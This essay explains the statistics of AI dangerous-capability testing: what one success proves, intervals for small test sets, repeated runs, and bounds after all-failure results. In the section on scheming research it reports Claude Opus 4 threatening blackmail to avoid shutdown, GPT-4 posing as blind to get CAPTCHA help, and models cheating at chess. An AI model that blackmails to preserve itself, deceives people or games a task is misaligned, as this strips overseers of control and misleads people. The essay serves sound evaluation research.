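The same reasoning applies to AI models. A model that doesn't know how to break into a well-defended server will almost never do it by accident, because it would have to get many specific steps right in sequence. The background rate is close to zero, as it is for the bead, so a single verified success is enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, agree that a completed task establishes a capability conclusively. They describe it as a lower bound on what the model can do, and add that it's unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another.

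All of this depends on the success being genuine. A model without the capability may still get a pass, and evaluators need to rule out several ways in which that could happen:

- The answer leaked. The model may have seen the solution in its training data, or found it on a web page during the test.
- A person helped. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, while posing as a blind person. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the web browsing, which the model could not do.
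- The scorer made a mistake. In a study of whether models cheat at chess, the researchers counted some merely unexpected moves as attempted "hacks". Summerfield and colleagues object that these may just have been bad moves.
- The model guessed. A model with a 1% chance of guessing correctly has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so evaluators need to report how many attempts they made.
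- Ordinary tools can do the same thing. If a free scanning program finds the security flaw by itself, a model that runs the program has shown that it can run a program.

The last of these is another case of the innocent bystander, in which the model was present when the task was completed but something else did the difficult part. Human help can also be unintentional. Clever Hans, a horse in the early 20th century, seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, until an investigator found that his trainer was unknowingly signalling when to stop. A tester who asks "are you sure?" only after wrong answers gives a model a similar signal.

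A likelihood ratio shows how much these possibilities matter. It is the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model without the capability would still get a pass, through any of the routes above. Even if a capable model always succeeds, the ratio can't be higher than this:

Likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

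One success should multiply an expert's odds that the model has the capability by 20. An expert who started with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should end with odds of 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%. That is a large change, but few people would call it proof. The table gives the probability after one success for different starting points, assuming that a capable model always succeeds.

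| Chance of a false pass | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

If a capable model would succeed only half the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 10 and the probabilities are lower. They can't be higher unless the chance of a false pass falls. Evaluators can reduce that chance by reading the full record of the attempt, changing the password and rerunning the task, or asking a second expert to check the result. If such checks cut it from 5% to 0.1%, the expert who started at 10% ends at 99%.

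A second success on a different task can provide nearly as much evidence. If its chance of a false pass is also 5%, and the two possible errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 400, which raises the same expert's estimate to 98%. But if the same faulty script graded both tasks, the second success adds very little. An evaluator with one surprising success will therefore often learn more from spending an afternoon checking it than from running several new tasks with the same weaknesses.

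### The dispute over anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, think that some research on AI scheming relies too heavily on striking examples. Scheming means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often an apt pair of signs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who describe an example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what conditions.

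Much of the argument has been about an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models access to a fictional employee's emails. The emails revealed that he planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, explains that the team deliberately removed the model's harmless options one by one. For instance, if it tried to email the chief executive, they added a line saying he was on a plane. The team wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" so that people would understand the risk. Lynch says the model could still have chosen to accept being replaced.

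Other researchers told Transformer that the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, felt that his work had been grouped with weaker studies, though Summerfield and colleagues had praised its control condition. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, argued that models change so fast that the field will keep needing quick, less rigorous exploration alongside careful experiments. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company had said prominently that the blackmail came from a stress test, and that researchers aren't necessarily to blame when others misreport their results. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, sided with the critics. He said that finding one prompt that produces a behaviour is not enough, and that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely.

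Orallo's question is the right one for claims about what a model tends to do. A tendency is a rate, and one example is almost no evidence of a rate, especially when researchers kept changing the scenario until the behaviour appeared. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. You would have to watch many more calls to know whether the player is a cheat or made a mistake.

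The objection is weaker for claims about what a model can do. One serve at 200 kilometres an hour shows that the same player can serve that fast, provided the speed gun works. Pressure from the researchers also matters less. The blackmail study is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour because it removed the model's other options, but testers apply such pressure on purpose to find the limits of a model's ability. One transcript is enough to show that the model could find the affair in the emails, connect it with the planned shutdown and write a coherent threat.

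Anecdotes can mislead about capabilities as well as tendencies. They misled the ape researchers, who were making a claim about capability. Washoe made so many signs that some apt combinations were likely to occur by chance, and trainers who expected language were both giving the cues and interpreting the results, so the background rate of apparent successes was well above zero. An expert who chats with a model for hours and then reports its most impressive remark about virology has a similar problem. A working attack on a server is much better evidence, because the attack either gains access or doesn't, and another person can run it again. Replication is still useful for checking that the success was real, but one or two repeats may be enough.

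Some people argue that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should count any sign of it as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues disagree, arguing that letting the stakes influence how researchers read the evidence encourages groupthink. Separating evidence from recommendations, as GRADE does, can avoid this disagreement, because someone can then call the evidence weak and still recommend precautions.

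In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Oxford researcher Harry Mayne suggests that one demonstration that a model is capable of something is enough to show that a threat is worth studying. Deciding how much money and effort the threat deserves, he argues, requires measuring how often the behaviour would occur in realistic use. Mayne accepts that frightening demonstrations probably attract more funding than they misdirect, but thinks they also damage the field's credibility and make progress harder to measure.

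How much a single success matters depends partly on who would cause the harm. If the worry is that a criminal will use a model to attack a hospital's network, the main question about the model is whether it can do the work, since the criminal supplies the intention. If the worry is that a model will attack the network unprompted, a successful attack on a tester's instructions shows that the model can do it, but not whether it would do so without being told to.

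## How uncertain is a score based on five, ten or twenty cases?

One verified success can show that a model is able to do something, but measuring how often it succeeds takes many more cases. If a model solves 7 of 10 hacking tasks, its score is 70%, but its true success rate, the share it would solve of a very large number of similar tasks, could easily be 50% or 85%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed using a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%.

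### The binomial model

The usual starting point is the binomial model, which treats each case like the toss of a biased coin. Every case has the same probability p of success, and no result affects the next. The cases needn't be equally hard. If a tester picks them at random from a large pool, p is simply the share of the pool that the model would solve. The probability of exactly k successes in n cases is then:

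P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among n cases, and the rest of the formula is the probability of each arrangement. Two successes can be arranged among five cases in 10 ways. If p is 50%, each arrangement has a probability of 1 in 32, so the chance of scoring exactly 2 of 5 is 10 in 32, or 31%.

Small sets often produce misleading scores. On ten cases, a model with a true success rate of 50% will score 30% or lower about 17% of the time, and 70% or higher another 17% of the time. Two evaluators could each write ten equally good tasks, test the same model and reach very different conclusions about it.

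### Why the textbook formula fails

In practice, nobody knows p, and the evaluator has to work back from the score. The textbook method takes the observed score, p̂ = k/n, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Miller (2024) recommended this approach in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* to AI developers, few of whom then reported any uncertainty. The approach relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

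For 14 successes in 20 cases, the formula gives a range of 50% to 90%, which is reasonable. For 2 of 5, it gives −3% to 83%, and a success rate can't be negative. For 10 of 10, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies that the model never fails. But a model with a true success rate of 80% would pass all ten tasks about 11% of the time. The interval also has zero width when a model fails every case.

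In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly the formula performs. They picked 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

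The shortfall is much larger with fewer cases. A direct calculation on the same assumptions gives coverage of about 77% for ten cases and 50% for three. At ten cases, nearly all of the shortfall comes from intervals that collapse because the set contains only successes or only failures. This happens in 2 of every 11 sets, because all 11 possible scores are equally likely when true rates are spread evenly.

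The bootstrap, a popular alternative, did poorly too. It creates thousands of imitation datasets by drawing repeatedly from the real results, so if all ten real results are successes, every imitation dataset contains only successes and the interval collapses. Bowyer and colleagues also found collapsed intervals in real data, including a set of 15 competition mathematics problems and a 20-question test in which models had to type words using a separate tool for each letter.

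Bowyer and colleagues agree that the formula works for tests with thousands of questions, and Miller's examples had between 164 and 9,622. The problems arise when people apply the same advice to a set of ten.

### Intervals that work for small sets

The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated directly from the binomial model. For a score of 2 out of 5, the lower end, about 5%, is the true rate at which scoring 2 or more would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end, about 85%, is the true rate at which scoring 2 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. This method guarantees coverage of at least 95% if the binomial model holds. Coverage is usually higher than that, so the intervals are wider than they need to be.

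The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of from the observed score. It keeps every p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

The Wilson interval is centred on the score the model would have had with nearly four extra cases, half of them successes. This pulls extreme scores towards 50% and stops the interval from shrinking to zero width when the model passes or fails every case. The adjustment makes little difference in a large test. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of 264 successes in 300, where the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is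 83.8% to 91.2%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believed about p before the test. With a uniform prior, where every rate is equally plausible, the updated belief after k successes in n cases is the beta distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which for 2 of 5 is Beta(3, 4). Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior.

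The table gives 95% intervals for several scores by each method.

| Score | Textbook formula | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | −3% to 83% | 5% to 85% | 12% to 77% | 12% to 78% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 35% to 93% | 40% to 89% | 39% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 50% to 90% | 46% to 88% | 48% to 85% | 48% to 85% |
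| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval, which both had close to the right coverage at every size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for sets of under 100 cases and also chose Wilson for a single pass rate. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, a cutoff chosen for practical reasons to cover many methods. The exact interval for 2 of 5 is still valid, but so wide that it rules out very little.

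Adding cases narrows an interval slowly because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the width takes about four times as many. An evaluator would need about 80 cases to estimate a true rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points either way.

A wide interval can make it hard to tell whether a model's true rate is above a developer's cutoff. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, point out that few people would call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%, yet a developer who looks only at the score would do so with a cutoff of 25%. They propose deciding by the probability that the true rate is above the cutoff. With a uniform prior and a cutoff of 50%, that probability is 34% after a score of 2 of 5, 89% after 7 of 10 and 96% after 14 of 20. The last two scores are both 70%, but 14 of 20 is much stronger evidence that the true rate is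 above the cutoff.

These probabilities depend on the prior. Suppose an evaluator expects a success rate of 10%, based on earlier models, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 cases. After a score of 2 of 5, the evaluator's estimate is (2 + 2)/(20 + 5), or 16%. A uniform prior would give 43%. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that only the test results determine the interval. Evaluators who want to use earlier evidence should at least choose the prior before they see the score.

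### Many runs of a few cases

Running the model several times on each case reduces only the uncertainty caused by its inconsistency on that case. The uncertainty from having few cases remains, because a different ten cases might have been easier or harder.

Statisticians measure the balance between the two with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between cases. If ρ is 0, a repeated run is as informative as a new case. If ρ is 1, the model always passes or always fails a given case, and repeating it adds nothing. With m runs of each case, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

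Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give as much information as the actual runs. It equals the total number of runs divided by the design effect. Suppose an evaluator runs ten cases 100 times each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 1,000 runs give as much information as about 20 independent runs (1,000/50.5). Running the same ten cases more times would barely help, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of cases divided by ρ, which here is 20.

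Ignoring this can make a result look far more precise than it is. If the model succeeded in 700 of the 1,000 runs, the textbook formula would give an interval of 67% to 73%. With an effective sample size of 20, the interval is about the same as for 14 successes in 20 runs, which is 48% to 85%.

The correlation can be higher than 0.5 in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two versions of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. At the median, ten cases could not provide more information than about 13 independent runs, however many times each case was repeated. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

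These figures would differ for other tests. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that made the models' answers fairly consistent, and more varied answers would have lowered the correlation (ρ). Problems of medium difficulty also lower it. Miller describes a hypothetical test in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. In that test, ρ is one third, and each case could be worth up to three independent runs. Evaluators can estimate ρ from two or three runs per case, but an estimate from only ten cases will be rough.

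Whether the small number of cases matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar ones. Repeated runs are enough to estimate accuracy on the fixed set. If the ten cases were the only ten ways to carry out an attack, an evaluator could run each one 100 times and know the model's average success rate quite precisely. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set, but only half as wide as it should be for new problems.

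Like repeated runs, near-copies of a case may add little information. Ten attacks on slightly altered versions of one network may provide little more evidence than one attack. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. Grading the same answer repeatedly is also no substitute for new cases. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same AI model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

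A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and some models do better with one scaffold than another. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 tests of AI agents. The tests ranked combinations of model and scaffold very reliably, scoring 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their reliability for ranking models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding any number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. If an evaluator has tried only one scaffold, an interval computed from the cases therefore leaves out the uncertainty about how the model would score with another, however many cases it attempted.

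### What hierarchical models add

A hierarchical model estimates several related success rates together. Suppose a set contains four groups of five hacking tasks, and a model solves 4 of 5 in one group but only about 30% of the tasks in the others. Estimating each group separately gives 80% for the first group based on only five tasks, while combining all the groups into one estimate hides the difference between them. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' true rates come from a common distribution and moves each group's estimate part of the way towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

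The size of the pull depends on how much weight the other groups get. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a simple version in which prior evidence counts as two observations. With s successes in n cases and a prior average of m, the estimate is:

(2m + s) ÷ (2 + n)

If the average across groups is 30% and counts as two observations, the estimate for the group with 4 of 5 is (0.6 + 4)/7, or 66%. If the average counted as ten observations, the estimate would be 47%. A full hierarchical model estimates this weight from the data, giving the average little weight if the groups differ a lot and more if they are alike.

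Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that such models give stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points. The models can also represent runs within cases and cases within groups, so 1,000 runs are not counted as 1,000 cases. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. But they generated the data from that same model, which favoured it.

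The extra precision comes from an assumption called exchangeability. Before seeing the results, the evaluator must have no reason to expect any particular case or group to differ from the others. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, lists this as a condition for software that uses hierarchical models to decide when a test has enough data. The assumption often fails in dangerous capability evaluations. For example, a virologist who writes four routine tasks and one very hard one has good reason to expect a different result on the hard one. The evaluator can include difficulty in the model, but five cases provide very little information about its effect.

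If a model is much better at one dangerous skill than at the rest, partial pooling will also understate the danger, because it pulls that skill's estimate towards the average. With only four groups, the data provide little information about how much the groups differ, so the size of the pull depends largely on the evaluator's prior. NIST notes that mixed models, a family that includes hierarchical ones, require more assumptions than simple averages but give some means of checking them. Those checks are weak when there are few cases. Evaluators who report a pooled estimate should publish the raw score for each group beside it.

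### Comparing two small sets of results

Evaluators often want to know whether a new model is more capable than an old one, or whether a safeguard has reduced a model's success rate. Suppose the old model solves 3 of 10 cases and the new one solves 7 of a different 10. The standard test for such small numbers is Fisher's exact test. It calculates the probability that 10 successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 7 if the models were equally capable. This probability, the two-sided p-value, is about 0.18. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less, so they wouldn't count this as a significant difference.

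That doesn't mean the models are equally capable. If the true rates were 30% and 70%, a comparison with ten cases per model would reach significance only about 24% of the time. This probability of detecting a real difference is called the test's power. Raising it to 80%, a common target, would take nearly 30 cases per model, or about 100 per model if the true rates were 50% and 70%. A developer who tests a safeguard on ten cases and finds "no significant change" has learned very little about whether it works.

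Giving both models the same cases helps, because a hard case is then hard for both. Suppose the new model solves all three of the cases that the old one solved, plus four more. The models then disagree on only those four cases. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability that all four would favor the same model would be 0.125. The McNemar mid-p test, which Arawjo recommends, counts the observed result at half weight and gives 0.06. That still isn't significant, but it is a good deal stronger evidence than 0.18.

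The totals alone can't show this. If the old model had solved exactly the three cases that the new one failed, the scores would still be 3 and 7, but the models would disagree on all ten cases and the probability would rise from 0.125 to 0.34. Developers who want outsiders to compare models should therefore publish the result for each case, which they can do without revealing the task.

Recommendations conflict on how to estimate the difference between two models' scores on the same cases. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo found that an older formula, the Bonett-Price interval, ran faster and had better worst-case coverage. Both found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

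Graded scores also give more information per case. Under pass or fail marking, a model that completes nine of the ten steps in an attack gets the same zero as one that can't start. Near a 50% pass rate, pass or fail results have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If graded scores between 0 and 1 had a standard deviation of 0.25, their average would be as precise as a pass rate from four times as many cases. In tests by Pilditch, software that stopped each evaluation once the estimate was precise enough cut the number of planned runs by an average of 95% with continuous scores and 73% with pass or fail results. These two percentages are only loosely comparable because the two kinds of score came from different tasks and models.

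Partial credit can mislead if the last step is the hard one, because a model with an average score of 0.9 may never complete an attack. An evaluator whose threshold is based on completed attacks still needs to report their number. Graders also make errors, especially when they are AI models. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when the AI's agreement with human graders was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

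### What the cases are a sample of

All of these intervals for wider success rates assume that the cases resemble a sample from some larger population, and no formula can check that assumption. Miller imagines the questions being drawn at random from an infinite "super-population" of possible questions. This is plausible for a test made up of thousands of arithmetic problems written by the same recipe. It is much harder to say what population a specialist's ten tasks about a particular attack were sampled from.

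Cases selected by a fixed rule may still not be a random sample. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent programming problems on a public website, which left them no choice over individual problems, but they still called the idea of a wider population an idealisation. A specialist usually has more choice. If the specialist discards tasks that earlier models solved easily, the remaining set will be harder, and the resulting interval will apply at best to tasks filtered in the same way.

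An interval of 40% to 89% for 7 of 10 is therefore a reasonable range only for the model's success rate on further tasks that the same specialist might have written by the same process, with the same scaffold and grading. More cases of that kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether the tasks represent the real threat. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats representing the threat as a separate requirement from having enough data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* also distinguishes generalising to more items of the same kind from generalising to the ability that people care about. If the specialist can't describe the process that produced the cases, it is safest to report the 7 successes and 3 failures as results on those ten tasks, without an interval for any wider rate.

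## What does it show when a model fails every case?

A model that fails all ten hacking tasks scores zero, but its true success rate may be well above zero. The same problem arises in medicine when a surgeon has never lost a patient, or when a small drug trial finds no serious side effects. Failing every task does rule out high success rates, and simple arithmetic gives the upper limit.

### The rule of three

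If a model succeeds on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, an evaluator rejects any rate at which this would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one-sided 95% upper bound, and it satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

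p ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in a 1983 *JAMA* article. Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on scans, and it causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent describes 167 patients with no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, a series of 167 patients would still have no reactions 78% of the time.

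Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were then reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. They stated it for series of more than 30 patients. In smaller series it overstates the bound, and the exact formula is easy to use:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases, all failed | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
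|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% | just under 1% |

An evaluator therefore needs 299 cases without a success to bring the bound below 1%. Writing them would take about 2,400 hours at eight hours per case, which is roughly what each web-research task in *Mind2Web 2* took.

The bound for ten cases, 26%, is high for a dangerous skill. A model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another ten tasks, and an attacker with ten possible targets may need only one success. A two-sided interval, like the exact interval for a score of 2 out of 5, has an upper end of 31% for ten failures, so evaluators should say which kind they are using. If some cases are near-copies of each other, the true bound is higher, because near-copies tend to fail together.

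Testing several skills raises the bound too. Suppose a model fails ten cases in each of five skills. Each bound of 26% has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could approach 25%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the five skills, which raises each bound to 37%. For larger sets of cases, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the approximation ln(M/0.05)/n for M categories, or 4.6/n for five skills. The paper cautions against correcting only for the categories with no successes, so an evaluator who tests five skills and sees successes in three must still correct for all five.

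### Failing every step of a longer task

Developers sometimes split a long dangerous task into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one, because it would almost never complete the whole task in a test. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what it implies about an attacker who keeps trying when the model fails at every milestone, and show that the answer depends on how much progress is lost with each failed attempt.

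Suppose a task has four milestones, and each attempt at a milestone has a 10% chance of success. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is under 1%. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about 99%.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a test with ten failed attempts at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The number is at least 169 if every failure resets the task, but only ten if the attacker keeps their progress. A hacker who has installed a back door on a server can often return to it after a failure, so the lower figure may be more realistic for cyberattacks. Both figures assume that the model never does better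 in a real attack than it did from the prepared positions, and the test can't show whether that is true.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The upper bound shows which success rates are still plausible. It doesn't show how much a clean result should reassure someone who already has an opinion. Kaur answers that with a likelihood ratio that compares a worrying success rate, p, with an acceptable rate that is some fraction r of it:

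Likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp))ⁿ

Kaur mostly considers tests that count a model's harmful answers to a fixed list of harmful requests, but the formula applies to any independent cases. AdvBench, a well-known public list, has 520 requests. If the worrying rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, getting no harmful answers to the 520 requests has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which cuts the odds of the worrying rate about 14-fold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result has a ratio of 0.77, and the odds fall by less than a quarter.

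The ratio gets closer to 1 as the harm becomes rarer, because a clean result becomes likely under both hypotheses. At a rate of 0.01%, a model would give no harmful answers to the 520 requests 95% of the time. At half that rate, it would give none 97% of the time. A clean result is therefore very little evidence for one rate over the other.

Ten hand-written cases can provide strong evidence or almost none, depending on the success rates being compared. If a capable model would succeed on half the cases and a harmless one on 5%, ten failures cut the odds that the model is capable about 600-fold. If the rates are 5% and 2.5%, ten failures only multiply those odds by 0.77, the same as 520 failed requests at rates fifty times lower. A small, clean set can therefore rule out that a model usually succeeds, but not that it succeeds one time in twenty.

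Kaur also calculates the worrying rate at which one success in n cases would carry as much evidence as a clean result:

p ≈ ln(1/r) ÷ (2n(1 − r))

If the acceptable rate is half the worrying one, this crossing rate is about 0.13% for 520 requests and 7% for ten cases. A single success is stronger evidence than a clean result below the crossing rate, and weaker evidence above it. Kaur uses this to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. At a worrying rate of 1%, Kaur points out, a clean result on 520 requests provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer.

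That comparison shows less than it seems to, because both results in this example favour the acceptable rate. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 requests, so seeing only one also suggests that the true rate is lower. A single success counts as evidence of danger only at rates below about twice the crossing rate, or roughly 14% for ten cases. The comparison also concerns only how often a model succeeds, whereas one verified success would establish that it can.

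### Why an expert's session counts as one trial

An expert who adapts to the model's answers may find a capability that a fixed list of requests would miss. To allow for this, Kaur replaces the success rates with two detection rates. One, q₁, is the probability that the procedure brings out the behaviour in a model that poses an elevated risk. The other, q₀, is the probability that it does so in an acceptable model. If the procedure finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

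Likelihood ratio = (1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Suppose an expert's session would detect the capability with probability 0.9 if the model were dangerous and 0.1 if it were acceptable. Finding nothing is then 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, as likely with a dangerous model as with an acceptable one. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of danger at 10%. If a dangerous model succeeded on 0.1% of the requests in a fixed list and an acceptable one on 0.05%, about 4,400 requests would all have to fail to provide the same evidence. The expert's session provides so much evidence because a dangerous model would usually have produced a different result.

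An expert may send a hundred messages in one session, but Kaur counts the session as one trial because each message depends on the answers before it. If the expert starts with the wrong idea, all hundred messages may fail for the same reason. A second trial must start from scratch, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

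The table shows how much the weight of a clean result depends on q₁. It assumes that q₀ is 0.1 and that the probability of danger was 50% before the test.

| Detection rate for a dangerous model (q₁) | Probability of danger after one clean session | After three clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

The last column is optimistic if the three experts share a blind spot, such as not knowing about a useful tool. A high q₁ also isn't enough by itself. If a procedure brings out the behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean sessions provide less evidence than one clean session with a procedure that brings it out in 90% and 10%. For this reason, Kaur objects to reports that give only an attack's success rate.

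Evaluators can't estimate q₁ from a clean result, because a procedure that never detects the capability would also produce one. To find out how often the procedure detects the capability, they need to test it on a positive control, which is a model or person known to have the capability. Kaur reports that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the detection rate. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models that are known to be acceptable. If evaluators know only that q₀ is below some figure, they can use that figure to get a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

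A positive control with few runs gives only a rough estimate of q₁. If a procedure detects the capability in nine of ten runs on a reference model, the 95% exact interval for q₁ extends down to 56%. At that value, with q₀ still at 0.1, a clean session would only halve the odds of danger, rather than divide them by nine. An evaluator who runs the control only once or twice to save the budget for the new model will have little idea how much a clean result lowers those odds.

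### A formal test for absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator names a success rate that would matter, say 10%, and assumes that the model's rate is at least that high. The evaluator rejects that assumption only if a model with a 10% rate would do this badly or worse less than 5% of the time. That requires at least 29 cases if the model never succeeds, 46 if it succeeds once and 61 if it succeeds twice. Ten cases are too few even if the model fails them all, because a model with a 10% rate would do so 35% of the time.

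Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and concluded that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. The test sets that developers disclosed for their 2025 models show how easily this can happen. Even if a model failed all five of the simulated network attacks that OpenAI used on GPT-5, its success rate on similar attacks could be 45%. If it failed all 23 of Anthropic's private hacking challenges, its success rate on similar challenges could be 12%.

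A test can also be too strict. If a harmless model succeeds on 1% of cases by luck, it has only a 75% chance of failing all 29 cases. To keep both error rates below 5%, the evaluator would have to plan 61 cases and allow up to two successes.

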